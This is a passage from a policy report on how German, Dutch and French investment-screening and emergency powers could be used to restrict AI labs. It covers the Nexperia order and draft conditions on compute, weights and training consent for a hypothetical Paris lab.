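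Germany can open a review on its own initiative for up to five years, longer than the 15-month minimum that EU law will require from 2028. But the two-month deadline for opening one starts as soon as the ministry knows about a contract, so officials cannot wait to see how an AI lab develops under its new owner before deciding whether to act.

### The test of likely impairment

Germany used to require an actual and sufficiently serious danger before the government could intervene. *Investitionsrechtliche Kontrolle von Grundstückserwerb ausländischer Investoren in Deutschland* (2026), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service, explains that Germany lowered this standard to a "likely impairment" (*voraussichtliche Beeinträchtigung*) of public order or security when it adapted its law to the EU's 2019 screening regulation. The ministry can therefore act on a forecast, which helps if it is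 worried about an AI model that does not exist yet.

The ministry's forecast must still concern the acquisition. The ministry may consider whether a foreign state controls or substantially finances the buyer, whether the buyer has harmed public security before, and whether it has probably committed certain offences. A foreign buyer that planned to copy a lab's weights to its home country would fit the test well. As in France, the case for refusal would be weak if the founders were going to build the same model without the acquisition.

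### Prohibitions and how the ministry enforces them

The ministry can prohibit the purchase or issue instructions to the parties and their affiliated companies. It can require regular compliance reports from an independent expert, at the companies' expense, or appoint an outside specialist to monitor them. Outside expertise would be useful for overseeing an AI company, because ministry officials may lack the skills to inspect its systems. The ministry often negotiates a contract with the parties instead of issuing instructions.

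To enforce a prohibition on a deal that has already closed, the ministry can:

- bar the buyer from using its votes, or limit their use;
- appoint a trustee to unwind the purchase at the buyer's expense;
- require a buyer that acquired its shares on a stock exchange to sell them again or hand them to a trustee.

A lawsuit does not suspend the order. The trustee must return the company to its earlier ownership, but these provisions do not require the trustee to interfere with the company's work in the meantime. If a US fund bought 40 per cent of a Berlin lab and the ministry prohibited the deal a year later, the trustee would deal with the shares while the lab continued training. The lab might also have to repay money it had already spent on chips, which could slow it more than the order itself.

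### Aixtron, Elmos, Siltronic and Heyer Medical

**The ministry can withdraw a clearance.** Aixtron, a company near Aachen, makes machines for producing semiconductors. In 2016 a Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, bid about €670 million for it, and the ministry issued a certificate of non-objection in September. In October the ministry withdrew the certificate and reopened the review, after US officials raised concerns about military uses of the technology. President Obama blocked the sale of Aixtron's US business in December, and the bid failed.

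Under the current act, the four-month deadline restarts when the ministry withdraws a clearance. New evidence about what an AI model can do might therefore lead to a second review of an investment, if the evidence was relevant to the investor. It would be harder to justify reopening the case just because the lab had improved its models.

**An EU buyer may count as foreign because of who owns it.** In November 2022 the federal government prohibited the German semiconductor company Elmos from selling its Dortmund chip factory to Silex of Sweden, which belonged to the Chinese group Sai Microelectronics. The ministry can trace ownership through a chain of companies, even where the foreign owner is a minority shareholder. As an example, Dechert cites concerns about the stake held by China's State Grid in CDP Reti, the holding company that controls the Italian gas network operator Snam.

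The Elmos factory kept running after the prohibition, and Elmos later sold it to a US company, Littelfuse. The government had prevented a Chinese group from owning the factory but had not reduced its output.

**Delay can end a deal.** GlobalWafers of Taiwan offered about €4.4 billion for Siltronic, a Munich maker of the silicon discs from which chips are cut. The offer required all official approvals by 31 January 2022. China's competition authority approved the deal only days before that date, and the German ministry said it needed more time to study the Chinese decision. The offer lapsed, although the ministry had not prohibited the deal. A long review may also threaten an AI lab that needs money for a training run, because an investor can lose interest while waiting.

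**Courts can annul a prohibition on procedural grounds.** The Berlin administrative court did so in November 2023, overturning the government's April 2022 prohibition of Beijing Aeonmed's purchase of Heyer Medical, which makes anaesthesia and ventilation equipment. Under the current act, the ministry has another four months to decide after a court overturns its order, so it may be able to correct some mistakes. The case suggests that a buyer may do better to examine the ministry's procedure than to argue about national security.

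### Cases in 2025

Germany had 78 national review cases in 2018. In 2025 it had 339, the highest number so far, according to *Germany’s FDI Review in 2025* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the ministry's figures. Defence-specific cases more than doubled in a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National cases | 261 | 339 |
| Cross-sector | 223 | 259 |
| Defence-specific | 38 | 80 |
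| Cases from other member states under the EU mechanism | 308 | 451 |

The ministry opened an in-depth review in 31 of the cases from 2025. By 15 January 2026 it had restricted 8 acquisitions, about 2 per cent of that year's cases, through prohibitions, instructions or contracts with the parties. The number will probably rise, because 45 cases were still pending. It understates the ministry's influence because it leaves out deals that the parties abandoned during a review and cases in which an investor only gave assurances.

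Even so, Germany intervenes much less often than France, which attached conditions to about half of its approvals in 2025. Part of the difference may come from how the two countries count interventions. The French minister writes an investor's commitments into the approval, whereas the German ministry may accept an assurance that never appears in the statistics.

US investors made 159 of the 2025 filings, British investors 41 and Chinese investors 33. The ministry can approve a buyer owned by a foreign state. In November 2025, according to Dechert, it cleared the takeover of the chemicals company Covestro by XRG, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's state oil company. This matters for AI labs because Gulf state funds are among the largest investors in AI.

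### German AI developers

Information and communications technology had the most cases of any sector in 2025, with 64, but the published figures do not show how many involved companies that developed AI models. None of the prohibitions made public up to 2025 concerned an AI model developer.

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that became Germany's best-known developer of language models, shows why a large funding round may avoid review. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, mainly from German backers such as the retail group Schwarz, Bosch and SAP. The cross-sector review does not apply to German investors unless they act for someone abroad. The US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise also took part, but the review would have covered its investment only if it acquired at least 20 per cent of the votes, or 25 per cent if Aleph Alpha fell outside the AI entry. Much of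 the money was research funding and customer commitments, which carry no votes.

Germany could review a takeover of Aleph Alpha by a company from outside the EU and EFTA. If Aleph Alpha made security products for classified government material, the stricter defence-specific rules might also apply.

### The planned investment screening act

German governments have wanted for several years to move the screening rules into a single act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported in February that the previous coalition had collapsed before presenting a draft. The next coalition included the plan in its 2025 coalition agreement. In early 2026 the law firm Gleiss Lutz expected a draft in the first half of the year, and Ashurst's *What's new in FDI* (2026) reported that the government planned to publish the act by the middle of the year. The Bundestag briefing, finished in May 2026, still describes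 the review under the existing ordinance.

The government says it wants to make procedures faster and simpler and to reduce gaps, and Ashurst expects the act to cover more sectors. The act could also make the changes to the AI entry that the new EU regulation requires by January 2028.

### Orders in a single case

Sections 4 to 6 of the act contain the power that does not depend on an acquisition. Section 4 lets the federal government issue ordinances that restrict transactions and acts in foreign trade, or impose duties to act, on grounds such as essential security interests, foreign relations, and public order or security. Section 5 gives examples, including weapons and foreigners' purchases of German companies, and the word "particularly" shows that the list is not complete. The acquisition reviews are thus one use of a wider power.

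Section 6 (*Einzeleingriff*, or individual intervention) lets the ministry impose the same kinds of restriction or duty by order in a single case. The ministry needs the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries, but in an emergency it only has to consult them and the Bundesbank, the German central bank. Unlike a prohibition under the cross-sector review, the order does not need the approval of the whole federal government.

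The legal test is stricter, however. The ministry can act only to avert a danger that exists in the individual case, and a likely impairment is not enough. It must interfere with business as little as possible, and it can affect existing contracts only if the purpose of the order would otherwise be in serious jeopardy. It must lift the restriction when the reasons for it no longer apply.

An order normally expires after six months. To keep a restriction in force, the federal government has to adopt it as an ordinance, which does not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. The Bundestag has four months to demand that the government revoke the ordinance. Orders that restrict the money or economic resources of particular persons can last longer if the ministry says so in the order.

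The ministry has used section 6 for very different purposes. On 4 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it banned exports of masks and other medical protective equipment. The order applied to exporters in general and involved no acquisition. The ministry lifted the ban about two weeks later, after the EU introduced its own rules.

In April 2022 the ministry used the section against one company, Gazprom Germania, which owned gas storage and trading businesses in Germany. Its Russian parent had transferred it to new owners without the necessary approval, and they had ordered its liquidation. The ministry made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, the company's trustee until the end of September. The agency took over the shareholders' voting rights and could replace the managers. The ministry thus used a foreign trade order to take control of a German company's management,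 but it was responding to an acquisition and a decision by foreign owners, and it wanted the company to keep operating.

#### Trusteeship under the Russia sanctions

In February 2026 Germany created a separate legal basis for this kind of trusteeship over certain companies. Under the new section 6a, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as part of the *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (2026), the ministry can transfer the shareholders' voting rights to a federal body. That body can appoint, dismiss and instruct managers. The ministry can also require the company to get the body's consent before using its assets, and it must check every six months whether the trusteeship is still justified.

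A federal body with these powers could tell a lab's managers to stop a training run. But section 6a applies only if EU sanctions against Russia prohibit business with the company, the company or an affiliate carries out one of the 27 listed activities, and there is a concrete danger. An AI lab would qualify only if it were acting for a sanctioned Russian company. Parliament's narrow conditions and rules on compensation also make it harder to argue that section 6 already allows the ministry to take over any company it considers dangerous.

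#### Sending weights and know-how abroad

Section 6 could probably cover transferring model weights to another country. The act counts software and technology as goods, and its definition of an export includes making them available electronically to people outside the EU. A lab could argue that weights are neither software nor technology, since they are numbers that a program uses, but this would not help it much. Section 6 applies to acts in foreign trade generally, and foreign trade also includes services and "other types of trade".

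The same reasoning might apply to a lab in Germany that published its weights on the internet, since people outside the EU could download them. An order could come too late, however, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Sending weights to France would also count as foreign trade, though the ministry would have to consider the EU's rules on free movement.

The act also covers technical support, which it defines as any service connected with developing, making, testing or maintaining something, including training and advice by telephone or online. The ministry could in principle use section 6 to restrict the help that Firm C's engineers in Germany give their US colleagues in training a model, if it could show a danger in the individual case.

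The ordinance already requires licences for some technical support, but the rules are much narrower. Help given inside Germany needs a licence only if the export control office has told the provider that it is meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The rule on weapons of mass destruction does not apply to help for people in other EU countries or in certain partner countries, including the United States. Neither rule covers basic research or generally available information.

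#### Why purely domestic training falls outside

All these powers apply to foreign trade, which the act defines as trade in goods, services, capital and payments with foreign territories. Dealings between German residents count only if they involve foreign valuables or gold. A German-owned lab that trains a model with its own staff, on its own chips in a German data centre, does not trade with anyone abroad. The ministry therefore cannot use these powers to restrict the training, even if it shows that the model could harm people in other countries, because that danger is a reason to restrict foreign trade and not part of its definition.

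Few labs are that self-contained. Many rent computing capacity from American cloud companies, buy chips from abroad or serve foreign customers. Each of these dealings may count as foreign trade. A contract with an American company's German subsidiary might not, because the act treats the subsidiary as a German resident. The ministry could restrict the dealings that do count, and a lab that depended on them might have to stop training for a while. A lab that already had its chips could keep using them.

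## The Netherlands: the 2025 order freezing decisions at Nexperia

In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister gave himself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a technology company, although nobody was buying or selling it. He used a 1952 emergency law meant to keep essential goods available, rather than the Dutch investment screening law.

### Nexperia and Wingtech

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors, in very large numbers for cars, phones and solar panels. It is based in Nijmegen and grew out of NXP, the former chip business of the Dutch electronics group Philips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. Wingtech has been under US sanctions since late 2024, according to Bits&Chips.

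Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70 per cent of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia therefore needed its Chinese operations to supply most of its customers, and those operations relied on European wafers.

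### The Goods Availability Act

The Goods Availability Act (*Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*) dates from the early Cold War. Under the original text in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the official gazette, any minister may, with the economics minister's agreement, order whoever owns, possesses or uses goods to:

- leave the goods, their condition, their location and the way they are used as they are, unless the minister gives written permission for a change;
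- make changes that the minister specifies;
- stop consuming or processing the goods without permission;
- maintain them properly.

An order can require action abroad, and it binds anyone who later acquires the goods. Officials may enter premises and demand documents. If the holder disobeys, the minister can undo the breach at the holder's expense and require the holder's staff to help. A deliberate breach carries up to two years in prison. The state must compensate holders for the loss an order causes them.

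The 1952 text applied to war, the danger of war and related circumstances. The current wording is broader because it refers to keeping goods available "in preparation for emergencies", according to written questions from the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), so the emergency need not have begun. The minister decides whether an order is necessary. Taylor Wessing notes that no minister had used the Act before 2025.

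### The order of 30 September

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had been holding voluntary talks with Nexperia about economic security since late 2023. It then received what it considered serious signs that Zhang was harming the company. According to the ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned outside the Nexperia group. In a second letter, the ministry added that there were plans to close or sharply reduce the European factories and research sites once enough had been transferred. Zhang denies the allegations and is demanding €8 billion in damages, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports.

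On 30 September the minister, Vincent Karremans, ordered Nexperia and its subsidiaries, branches and offices not to change their assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year. The order let him block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. It did not let him stop ordinary production, which he said had to continue at every factory. He described the state as a supervisor and rejected reports that it had taken control of the company.

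The minister kept the order secret until 12 October, when others made it public. A department of his ministry supervised compliance. The head of the Dutch investment screening office later joined that department's management, according to *Government intervention*, a note on the case by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

### The Enterprise Chamber's measures

On 1 October several Nexperia directors requested an inquiry into the company's management from the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes about how companies are run. The court suspended Zhang that day. It had never before granted immediate relief without a hearing, according to *Nexperia*, a lawyer's account of the case (Hennis, 2025). The court also appointed a non-executive director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

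These measures rested on company law. The court had to decide whether there were good reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly, rather than whether Europe might run out of chips. Its provisional concerns included conflicts of interest, self-enrichment, risks to the group's finances and improper attempts to dismiss employees and fellow directors. The state took part only as an interested party, to explain its order.

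The minister could stop particular decisions, but the court went further by removing the chief executive and taking away the owner's votes. Wingtech kept its shares but had little influence, much like Pirelli's Chinese shareholder in Italy. Members of the Tweede Kamer later asked whether the minister's order would have been enough without the court.

A Dutch AI lab could face the same procedure if its directors seriously disagreed over safety. The advocate general, a senior public prosecutor, can also request an inquiry on grounds of public interest. But the court would examine whether the lab was well managed, and a profitable lab with a united board could pass that test while building a dangerous model.

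### Retaliation and suspension

China reacted on 4 October, before the order was public, by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers and electronics companies ran short of them, and some firms had to stop production.

On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, under which companies could apply for exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks. He explained that China seemed to be granting licences, that a suspension would help the talks, and that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had worried him. He also relied on the court's measures, which stayed in force. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites. Since the order could last at most one year, it should have expired at the end of September 2026, unless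 the suspension paused that period.

### The dispute in 2026

Nexperia remained split after the suspension. Its Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The subsidiaries have since found Chinese wafer suppliers.

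On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full inquiry and kept Zhang suspended. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026), the court found valid reasons to doubt the earlier management and also pointed to some of Wingtech's actions since October. Both sides then went to court for money and control:

- In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), alleging that they had helped to enforce discriminatory Dutch measures.
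- In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.
- In November Nexperia brought a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain.
- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

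The court-appointed managers have proposed a split in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and outside investors would take a majority of the rest. Wingtech calls the proposal expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

Nexperia's revenue held steady at $2.04 billion in 2025, but it booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of the five subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It is hard to say how much of these losses the minister's order caused, because the court removed Zhang and took away the owner's votes at almost the same time.

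### Why the minister did not use the Vifo Act

The Netherlands normally screens investments under the Vifo Act (*Wet veiligheidstoets investeringen, fusies en overnames*), in force since June 2023. The Act covers investments in vital infrastructure, managers of high-tech business campuses and firms with sensitive technology. It applies retroactively only to investments made after 8 September 2020, so it does not cover Wingtech's 2019 purchase of Nexperia.

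Even if Nexperia had been bought later, the minister would have had a problem, because he objected to what its sitting chief executive was doing with the company's assets. He might have been able to review the sale of a whole factory to Zhang's own firm as an acquisition, but the gradual removal of equipment, money and patents gave him no obvious transaction to review.

AI was not on the Vifo Act's list of sensitive technologies when the Act took effect. The government has since planned to add AI, biotechnology and several other fields by decree. Whether or not that decree is already in force, the Netherlands will have to meet the EU's minimum screening requirement for AI from January 2028. The Act will still apply only to investments.

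### Whether models and computing services are "goods"

The 1952 definition of goods included intangible things, which would have covered model weights fairly easily. The Act now uses the Civil Code's definition, under which goods are property rights and things, meaning tangible objects that people can control. Staatsblad's *Invoeringswet Boeken 3, 5 en 6 nieuw B.W* (1989), which adapted older statutes to the new code, put the same definition of things into another emergency law, the Requisition Act, and allowed ministers to requisition property rights too.

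| Asset | Is it a good? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, data-centre buildings | Yes | They are tangible |
| Patents, copyright in training code | Yes | They are property rights |
| Rented computing capacity | Probably, indirectly | A service is not a thing, but the customer's contractual right to it is probably a property right, and the provider's machines are things |
| Model weights | Doubtful | The drive that stores them is a thing, but the numbers are not, and it is uncertain whether any property right protects them |

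The minister could avoid much of the doubt about model weights by directing his order at the lab's machines. A ban on changing how a lab uses its chips would fit the wording of the 1952 Act, which expressly covers how goods are used. The minister also read the Act broadly in the Nexperia order, which covered business activities and personnel. Neither is a good in the ordinary sense, and a court might not accept so wide a reading.

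### Using the same order against an AI lab

The Act requires neither a transaction nor a foreign owner. If Firm A, the Italian-owned lab with no outside investors, were in Amsterdam, the minister could address an order to it directly. The Italian, French and German screening rules do not give their governments that power.

The Act's purpose is the main obstacle to using it to stop AI training. Karremans acted to keep chips available, whereas an order to stop training would make a product unavailable. The minister might argue that hospitals or the armed forces needed the lab's chips in an emergency and reserve them for that use, which would stop the training as a side effect. But if his real aim was to stop the research, the lab could accuse him of using the power for the wrong purpose.

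An order modelled on the Nexperia one would also restrict an AI lab less than its wording suggests. It would forbid changes but let ordinary work continue, and for a lab already training models, that includes training. The minister might be able to stop the lab from moving to a much larger data centre or taking on a new research team if he could show that the step threatened supply or know-how, but he could seldom show this if the lab were merely expanding. He would also have to consider compensation, which could be very large if an order set the lab back a year.

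Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries acted independently even though the order applied to them. An AI developer could do this more easily because it doesn't need a factory to continue its work elsewhere. If Firm C were in the Netherlands, its US parent would probably already hold copies of the code and weights.

Retaliation could come quickly too. China responded within four days by restricting a product that other European firms depended on. The United States could do the same with chips or cloud services. Losing them would hardly undermine a halt to AI training, but the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that rely on them would press the Dutch government to give way, much as the chip shortage put pressure on it in 2025.

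## Limiting AI development through conditions on a deal or resolution

Suppose Firm B, the Paris lab, has agreed to sell 26 per cent of its shares and votes to a US fund for €300 million. Firm B does research for an electricity company, so the sale needs the economy minister's approval. A Treasury official who thinks Firm B's models are becoming dangerous can recommend that the minister refuse the sale, let the review take as long as the law allows, or approve the sale with conditions, such as placing a monitor in the firm.

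The calculations below assume that Firm B trains models one after another. Each training run lasts 90 days and costs €30 million in computing. Salaries and other costs add €10 million a month, so the firm spends €20 million a month in all.

### Refusing or delaying the sale

The French minister refused six investments in the three years to 2024 and found each time that no conditions would protect national interests, according to the French Treasury's *Foreign Investment Screening in France* (2025). Rimon's *M&A and Foreign Investment Control* reports that the state recently vetoed a deal involving the satellite operator Eutelsat, but approved the purchase of LMB Aerospace because it thought it could manage the risk with conditions. An official who wants to refuse Firm B's sale therefore has to explain why no condition would work. This is hard to do if the danger comes from Firm B's own research,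 because a refusal would leave that research unregulated.

Delaying a deal needs less justification. A full French review can take up to about 15 weeks. In 2024 the Treasury issued its conditional approvals an average of 19 business days before that limit, or about 11 weeks after filing.

The standstill does not bind Firm B's engineers. If they started a training run on the day of the filing, it would be 87 per cent complete by the average date of a conditional approval and would finish before the legal deadline.

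A long review does the most harm to a lab that is about to run out of money. But the Treasury reviews companies in financial difficulty faster, taking 20 working days on average in 2024. An official who wanted to use delay against a struggling lab would have to depart from that practice.

### The effect of cutting off funding

How much a refusal slows Firm B depends on its cash and its sales. The lab can continue until its monthly losses use up its cash.

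| Firm B's finances | Monthly loss | Cash lasts | Training runs finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 million in cash, sales of €5 million a month | €15 million | 2 months | None; the first is two thirds done |
| €120 million in cash, sales of €5 million a month | €15 million | 8 months | 2; the third is two thirds done |
| €120 million in cash, sales of €20 million a month | None | Indefinitely | No limit |

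The lab in the first row would run out of money before a full-length review ended, so delay alone could stop it. A refusal would take months to affect the lab in the second row, which would spend that time looking for other investors. The lab in the third row does not need the fund's money.

Firm B may easily find other funding. It could turn to French backers, sell a foreign fund a stake too small to need approval, or borrow from a bank. Photonis found another buyer the year after the minister refused Teledyne. A lab with eight months of cash might not survive a search that long, but it could make its money last longer by cutting staff or training smaller models.

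A refusal is more likely to stop a lab from expanding than to stop its current work. If Firm B's next model needed ten times as much computing, that run would cost about €300 million, the full price of the fund's stake. The lab in the second row could not pay for it alone, though it could still afford two more runs of the usual size. A refusal would therefore be more useful to an official who worries mainly about much larger models than to one who wants all training to end.

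### Drafting conditions

The French code sets four main aims for conditions: to keep sensitive activities running securely in France, to preserve know-how and prevent others from capturing it, to adapt the firm's governance and the investor's rights, and to keep the authorities informed. In French Business Law's translation, *Article R151-8 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, conditions are "primarily intended" for these purposes, so they can also have other aims. A condition with another aim must still be proportionate and ensure that the planned investment does not harm national interests.

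The same article requires the approval to name the investors who are responsible for compliance. This is awkward for a condition on training, because a fund with 26 per cent of the votes cannot tell Firm B's engineers what to do. The ministry would probably want Firm B to sign the commitments too. It could also ask the fund to pay in yearly instalments and to withhold the next instalment after a breach, which would give Firm B a reason to comply.

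The five conditions below are drafts for Firm B.

#### A ceiling on training compute

*Until the end of 2028, Firm B will not use more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train any model. The total includes later fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model whose weights Firm B builds on.*

This condition has the weakest legal basis of the five. None of the four aims is to limit a firm's activity, and the aim of keeping sensitive work going weighs against a limit. The best argument for the condition is that the fund's money pays for the larger run, so the investment creates the danger. That is convincing if Firm B could not otherwise afford the run, but not if it could pay for it out of its sales. Firm B could also argue that its general-purpose training is not part of the sensitive work it does for the electricity company.

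Officials can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Suppose Firm B runs 3,200 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak, the total is about 10^25 operations, roughly the ceiling. At 30 per cent the run would be well below the ceiling, and at 50 per cent well above it. An inspector who can count the chips but cannot read the usage logs therefore could not tell whether Firm B had complied.

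Firm B could also get around the ceiling by training a smaller model on answers from a larger one made elsewhere, or by finding methods that get better results from the same compute. It could help a partner abroad train a larger model too, but an official could forbid that by adding a sentence to the condition.

The closest precedents are the conditions Italy placed on UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM. UniCredit had to leave Russia and, for five years, keep the ratio of loans to deposits in Italy from falling. TAR Lazio annulled part of the decree in July 2025. The loan condition shows that a government can put a numerical requirement in an order, but it set a minimum for a useful activity, and a maximum for research would go much further.

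#### State consent before a new training run

*Firm B will set up a security committee. At least 30 days before any training run of more than 10^24 operations, the committee will send the plan to a government representative. Firm B will not start the run without the representative's written consent.*

This draft has a much better legal basis because it deals with governance. The French Treasury's examples of conditions include a security committee that oversees compliance and submits the firm's strategic decisions to a government representative for prior authorisation. The draft adds only that a large training run is a strategic decision.

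Firm B could also file a yearly training plan for approval, as Italian firms do with their 5G purchases. France's special share can let the state oppose decisions that change how a company operates protected assets, according to the Conseil d'État's *Protection des intérêts stratégiques dans les entreprises*. If the minister negotiated such a right for Firm B, as happened with LMB Aerospace, the state might be able to oppose a decision to use a data centre for much larger training runs.

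The notice period alone would not slow Firm B, because it could submit the plan for its next run on day 60 of the current one and start on time if the representative agreed. Only a refusal would stop the run, and the representative would have to justify each refusal by citing a threat to national interests. If the representative refused every plan, the condition would amount to a halt, and Firm B or the fund would probably challenge it in court.

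Officials could easily check whether Firm B had a consent letter for each run they knew about. A secret run, or one that Firm B split into smaller parts, would be harder to detect.

#### No transfer of weights outside the EU

*Firm B will keep the weights of its models on servers in the European Union. It will not give the fund, or anyone else outside the Union, a copy of the weights or access that would allow copying.*

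This condition fits the French rules best, because it prevents others from capturing know-how. In a close example from the French Treasury, a French company had to keep holding and operating a portfolio of patents in a sensitive medical field. The Italian decree on Pirelli similarly bars the sharing of sensitive company information with Sinochem. The draft extends the French example from patents to files, but is looser because the weights could move to Germany.

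Compliance would be harder to check than with patents. A patent register shows who owns a patent, but someone who copies model weights may leave no visible trace. Inspectors can examine access rights, download logs and encryption, but they cannot prove that no copy exists. Officials would also have to decide whether to allow American cloud providers, whose European data centres would satisfy the condition's wording even though the companies are subject to US law.

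The condition would barely slow development in Paris, but it would prevent the fund from taking the model to another lab, which could matter if the fund also owned one.

#### Outside security testing before release

*At least 60 days before offering a new model to anyone outside the company, Firm B will give it to a testing body that the minister has approved. Firm B will not release the model until it has corrected any serious faults that the body finds.*

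Firm B could hardly hide a breach, since it would have to offer the model to customers. A duty to give officials the test results would fall under the aim of keeping the authorities informed. The legal basis for banning release until the firm corrects faults is less secure, because the ban would need a link between the fund's investment and the danger. The fund's ability to press for an early release might provide that link.

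The closest French example is a condition that invites government departments to inspect one of the firm's industrial sites and check whether the firm has kept its promises. Under the draft, an outside body would judge the product itself and could delay its sale. Neither country's published record contains anything like that.

A test before release also happens after training. During a 60-day test, Firm B's engineers could complete two thirds of the next training run, perhaps with help from the model being tested.

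#### A government-approved director

*The fund will give one of its board seats to a director whom the minister has approved and who holds a security clearance. Firm B will send the director its training schedule, its compute budget and monthly logs of chip use. The director will report to the ministry every three months.*

French law expressly allows the minister to set terms for how an investor uses its rights, so the fund can carry out most of this condition itself. The closest precedents are the security-cleared director at TIM and the state's presence in LMB Aerospace's governing bodies. The draft condition adds only the chip logs and the quarterly reports.

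Officials could confirm the appointment at once and use the logs to check the other conditions. Because a single director can be outvoted, this condition alone would let the state learn about a large training run but not stop it. It would work best together with the consent requirement.

### How much a lab will accept

Firm B can refuse the conditions by giving up the sale, so how strict they can be depends on how much better the fund's offer is than the next one. Suppose French investors would pay €280 million for the same stake. The fund's offer is then worth €20 million more, which is what the lab spends in a month. Firm B might accept conditions amounting to a one-month pause, but it would rather sell to the French investors than pause for three months. If it had no other offer and little cash, it might accept almost anything short of closure.

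A condition as strict as a full halt would seldom take effect, because few investors would pay €300 million for a lab that could not operate. UniCredit withdrew its bid for Banco BPM in July 2025, citing the government's conditions, and the order to leave Russia was then no longer attached to a deal. SIPOTRA's *Mercato concorrenza regole e poteri speciali in un contesto geopolitico instabile* (2026) warns that very broad use of the golden power can make important deals fail, and says this has happened in some recent cases. For an official trying to slow an AI lab, a failed deal would have the same effect as a refusal.

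### Firm B day by day

In the following timeline, Firm B accepts all five conditions. The fund files a complete application on day 0, when the first training run begins, and the minister approves the sale after the average time for a conditional approval. The parties close the deal two weeks later, and the first yearly report is due a year after that. The calculation does not adjust for public holidays and assumes that the government representative consents to each run until day 540.

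| Day | Event | Runs finished | Progress of the current run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fund files its application | 0 | Starting |
| 42 | The first phase ends and the minister asks for further examination | 0 | 47% |
| 78 | The minister approves the sale with conditions | 0 | 87% |
| 92 | The parties close the deal | 1 | 2% |
| 105 | The second phase would have ended; silence would have meant refusal | 1 | 17% |
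| 153 | Last day to tell the ministry that the deal has closed | 1 | 70% |
| 457 | The fund sends its first yearly report | 5 | 8% |
| 540 | Firm B starts a run above the ceiling without consent | 6 | Starting |
| 554 | Officials learn of the breach and send formal notice | 6 | 16% |
| 569 | The minister can issue an injunction | 6 | 32% |
| 822 | The fund's second yearly report is due | 9 | 13% |

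Because the conditions depend on the deal closing, Firm B finishes one run and starts another before they take effect. It has finished five runs by the first yearly report. If officials relied only on yearly reports, they would not learn of the forbidden run until day 822, more than six months after it ended. The monthly chip logs are therefore more important than the yearly report.

The 14-day gap between the breach and the notice is based on the assumption that someone at Firm B informs the ministry. The fund then has the usual 15 days to comment. In an emergency, the minister can shorten this to five working days, according to French Business Law's *Article R151-11 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*. The minister could then act on day 561, with the run 23 per cent complete.

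The minister can add a daily penalty of up to €50,000 to an injunction. If Firm B ignored the order and finished the run, the penalty would come to about €3 million over the remaining 61 days, a tenth of the run's computing cost. The fund, not the lab, would owe this money. A fine could be much larger, because the maximum for a company is the highest of €5 million, 10 per cent of the target's yearly turnover and twice the value of the investment. The limit here would be €600 million.

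The minister's strongest option is to appoint an agent inside the company who can block board decisions. The agent would come too late for the run in progress but could block a vote on the next run, due to start on day 630. The decision to appoint the agent must state how long the appointment is likely to last.

The fund could also ask for looser conditions. The French Treasury accepts such requests when the economic or regulatory environment has changed unforeseeably. The fund might argue that a rival's much more powerful model was such a change and made the ceiling ruinous. The minister would then have to decide whether the ceiling was still necessary.

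Monitoring conditions on compute would require someone in the administration who understands the logs. In France, an interministerial committee checks compliance, drawing on each ministry's knowledge of its sector. SISSE, the state service for economic security, coordinates the follow-up with help from regional delegates, according to a guide by the Préfecture du Territoire de Belfort. This network is suited to monitoring conditions on factories and patents. In its summary of the 2025 evaluation of French screening, the Assemblée nationale calls for closer monitoring of conditions in general. Conditions on compute would be harder to monitor than most.

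The law gives officials enough access. As the Conseil d'État explains, neither the investor nor the company can cite legally protected secrets to withhold documents that officials need. The conditions could also require an outside auditor, paid by Firm B, as German law allows.

### If Firm B were in Milan

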